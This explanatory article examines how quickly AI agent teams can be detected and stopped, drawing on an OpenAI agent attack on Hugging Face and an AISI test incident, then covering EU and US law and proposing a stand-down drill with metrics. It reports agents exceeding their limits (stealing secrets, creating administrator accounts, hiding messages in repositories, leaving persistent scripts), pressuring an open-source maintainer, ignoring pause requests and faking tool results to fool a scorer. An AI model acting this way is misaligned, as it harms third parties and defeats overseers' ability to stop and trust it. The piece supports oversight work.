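At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators. OpenAI did not deliberately end the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed the agents unexpectedly.

The other agents continued after losing the coordinators. Almost a day later, early on 13 July, agents downloaded Hugging Face's private source code. By then the work had spread well beyond the agents that began it. The researchers traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments, directly or through other agents, from one prolific coordinator.

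Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI told it whose agents they were. Some of the agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait.

The agents also kept attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between an alert and the first action to stop ExploitGym runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine beneath their test environment and created a new administrator account. The alert had reported only unusual use of credentials, so staff first had to connect it to ExploitGym. They also had no tool to halt every run of a given kind across the company. OpenAI is now building one.

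Responders still had to clean up after the runs stopped. Early on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the model family mainly responsible. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

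Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If OpenAI had classed the alerts on 27 June and 19 July as severe, the rule would have called for a pause both times. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that the activity was real. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03, so the pause would have come by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the secrets. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

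### When agents told each other to wait

The agents developed their own intervention hooks. They posted messages such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with shared work, and sometimes the others complied. One agent asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset from Hugging Face, and they waited for its signal.

In another case, a team had agreed that only one agent could write to a shared file. The file disappeared, and that agent did not respond. A second agent tested a replacement, announced a countdown and uploaded the replacement when nobody objected. The first agent later thanked the second and agreed to hold off writing to the file.

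Other requests failed. One agent complained on the board that a group had "ignored our pause requests" and was blocking its queue. Another proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody answered in time, so the agent went ahead.

An agent could also get another agent to resume after it had paused. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system was unauthorised and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The message had no authority, but the first agent treated it as permission and continued.

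These holds did more to coordinate the attack than to restrain it. Like the halt signals in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, they also depended on agents choosing to comply. Nobody tested whether a hold from OpenAI's staff would have worked on the board, but the agents' mixed record with each other's holds gives little reason to rely on one.

### Detection time and stopping time

In a second incident, the agents were stopped much faster. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which some agents began acting against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

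On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began examining the agent's activity within minutes. They stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the affected machines.

| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
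| Start of the activity | 11 July, 04:38 UTC, when agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers | 25 July |
| Alert | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Morning of 28 July |
| Time to detection | 8 days and 7 hours | About 3 days |
| Time from alert to stop | 5 hours and 34 minutes until staff began stopping runs | Under an hour until every run had ended |

AISI's stopping time ends when its last run ended, while OpenAI's ends when the shutdown began. AISI also had less to stop. It had launched 122 runs in total, ten of which involved unsanctioned actions, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. AISI's figures are self-reported, though it plans an independent review by METR.

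In both cases, detection took far longer than stopping. Detection took up about 97% of the time between OpenAI's agents first extracting data from Hugging Face and the start of the shutdown, so even an instant stop after the alert would have come more than eight days too late. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, and the institute acknowledges that software monitoring the test in real time could have caught the behaviour sooner.

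Stopping agents quickly also does not remove the traces they have already left, which later agents can use. One of AISI's agents posted public messages offering to cooperate and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. After the shutdown, AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind.

### What the law requires and what agencies advise

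Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets the clearest legal duty to provide a stop. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. It was due to start in August 2026 for uses such as screening job applicants, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, the new date is 2 August 2028. Ordering shop supplies is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the purchasing team would probably fall outside Article 14 even then.

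Article 14 sets no time limit for a stop, but its "safe state" wording rules out some quick stops. If a team of agents froze while a payment was half finished, every agent would have stopped, but the team as a whole might not be in a safe state.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch and Emergency Button bills create no duties unless they become law. California has acted by executive order, which directs the state's own agencies and cannot by itself impose a general duty on private companies.

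Most of the detailed material is advice. CISA (2026) and its partner agencies released the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May. National Law Review counts more than 100 recommended practices in it, including updated procedures for responding to incidents. The guidance's central advice, as quoted in a TinyFish newsletter, is to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until methods for testing agents mature.

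One of those partners, the US National Security Agency (NSA), "encourages" organisations to adopt these measures but does not require them to. Practices from the US standards institute NIST, which issued a set with the NSA and CISA on 16 October, are also generally voluntary. The August advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which asks organisations to be able to halt agents at once, is not binding either.

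Plans for dealing with AI failures are at an early stage. The slides in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) cite a US government plan to add AI to existing incident response procedures. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment organisation that works with US government agencies, warns that few organisations are ready to respond to AI failures.

An operator may have to produce evidence even where no law requires a stop button. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI while investigating the incident, and that other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Without records made at the time, an operator will find it hard to show who received an alert, what they knew and when the agents stopped.

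### Is a working stop practical?

Critics of a duty to stop agents can point out that an operator has to find an agent before it can stop it. OpenAI needed ten days to find the last known version of the models involved, even though it controlled all the computers they ran on. This would be harder for a company whose agents work on other people's machines.

An operator can cut off an agent's access without finding the agent. Hugging Face withdrew the credentials of agents whose owner it couldn't identify, which shut them out. This works only if the operator withdraws every credential and also replaces any key that can produce new ones. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to create a new administrator credential.

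A stronger objection is that pauses disrupt work. OpenAI says its response to the incident, which included pausing some training, caused significant costs and delays. A rule that pauses work after every unresolved alert could make such costs and delays routine.

For the purchasing team, a 30-minute pause costs about €250, at the earlier rate of €500 an hour. If the pause could prevent the €4,000 loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 250/4,250, or about 6%. But ten false alarms a day would cost €2,500, and the manager would soon want to switch the monitor off. A strict rule for pausing therefore needs a monitor that raises few false alarms, or a quick check that clears most of them in a minute or two.

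Researchers who test agents deliberately switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, so a hook that interrupted every attack would ruin the test. AISI plans to flag or block only the actions that fall outside the test, as they happen, and to require testers to justify internet access. The boundary of a test is hard to define. AISI had not told its agents to avoid targeting real people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

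A single legal time limit would suit few systems. The purchasing manager has ten minutes before a wrong order becomes final. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several. A better rule would require each operator to identify the first irreversible harm its agents could do, and to show that it can detect and stop them before that harm occurs.

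### A stand-down drill

In a stand-down drill, the operator withdraws agents' authority in the middle of real or realistic work and checks what keeps running. In-Q-Tel promotes tabletop exercises, in which people prepare for an AI failure by working through an imagined one. People can learn from such an exercise that nobody knows who may order a stop, but not that a forgotten agent still has a working password.

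Suppose the purchasing manager arranges a drill with the supplier, which agrees to treat the morning's orders as practice. The manager doesn't warn the agents. At 10:05, the planner creates a second buyer to speed up the work. At 10:07, the first buyer has three quotes waiting and one order whose result hasn't come back. The manager now withdraws the team's authority to buy and makes four checks.

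1. **Queued orders.** The manager looks up the unresolved order in the supplier's records by its request number. The supplier accepted it at 10:07:03, after the stop, so it counts as a side effect. The three quotes must stay unused, and the ordering tool duly refuses the first buyer's next order at 10:08.
2. **Delegated work.** The manager lists every agent, scheduled job and script that the team started, and confirms that each has stopped. The second buyer has not. It places orders at 10:09 and 10:11 before the manager disables it.
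3. **Credentials.** A colleague tries each of the team's old credentials from a separate machine. The second buyer's still works, which explains the extra orders. The colleague also searches shared files for copies of passwords and keys.
4. **Independent logs.** The manager compares the agents' own record with the records of the supplier and the bank. Any order that appears in only one of them needs an explanation.

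Each check corresponds to something that went wrong in July. A list of running agents would not have been enough for the second check, because OpenAI's agents set up scripts that could send messages to the board after the agents had finished. The agents also left a program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds.

Checking independent logs matters because agents may alter their own records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had made a tool call appear to return a false result. These were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records, and that difficulty is a reason to keep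 a log that agents can't reach.

The drill ends with a restart. The manager corrects the second buyer's permissions, has the researcher collect new quotes, and confirms that the team neither repeats nor drops the accepted order. The company should run later drills at less convenient times, such as during a payment or on a weekend when the manager is away. As with maintenance pauses, it should keep records of drills out of the agents' training data.

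### Measuring a working stop

Four measures would let an operator compare one drill with the next.

| Measure | Definition | Result of the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Time to last side effect | Time from the stop command to the last outside change that the team caused | 4 minutes |
| Share of delegated work stopped | Delegated tasks with no side effects after a set limit, divided by all delegated tasks open at the time of the command | 4 of 5, or 80%, with a limit of one minute |
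| False stops | Stops of healthy teams per 1,000 hours of healthy work | Not measurable in a drill |
| Clean restarts | Restarts with no lost, repeated or outdated action, divided by all restarts | 1 of 1 |

The first measure counts changes in the world because an agent can be still while its work continues. It excludes changes that the controller makes to repair the damage, such as cancellations. The total delay in a real incident is

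(*t*<sub>alert</sub> − *t*<sub>start</sub>) + (*t*<sub>stop</sub> − *t*<sub>alert</sub>) + (*t*<sub>last</sub> − *t*<sub>stop</sub>)

The total stopping time is the time to detect the problem, plus the time to decide to stop the agents, plus the time from that decision to their last side effect. A drill measures only the third part unless the operator also plants a fault and waits for somebody to notice it.

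For OpenAI's incident, the first two terms are known but the third isn't, because the company's timeline gives when staff began stopping ExploitGym runs but not when the last run ended. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told them it couldn't feasibly reconstruct these in the time available. To report the third term, an operator has to record the time of every outside action from the beginning.

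The share of delegated tasks stopped can overstate how well a stop worked. In the drill, 80% of the tasks stopped, but in the remaining one a buyer was still spending €200 a minute, which the manager was trying to prevent. Operators should therefore also report how much harm the unstopped tasks could do.

Operators have to count false stops during normal operation. That count means little without the number of faults the monitor missed, because a monitor that never fires has no false stops.

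A few successful drills are weak evidence that a team will restart cleanly. If it does so in all 20 drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean restarts in a row, which is practical only with a simulated supplier.

No established benchmark appears to cover all four measures for teams of agents. Zhan and colleagues came closest, counting faulty outside actions after an alert and measuring how much healthy work survived in teams of seven. Every alert in their tests was correct, so they could not measure false stops. The halt-signal experiment and the tests for duplicate payments after a restore each cover one part of the problem, and both used single agents. For now, operators have to run the drill themselves to find out how their own teams of agents would respond.
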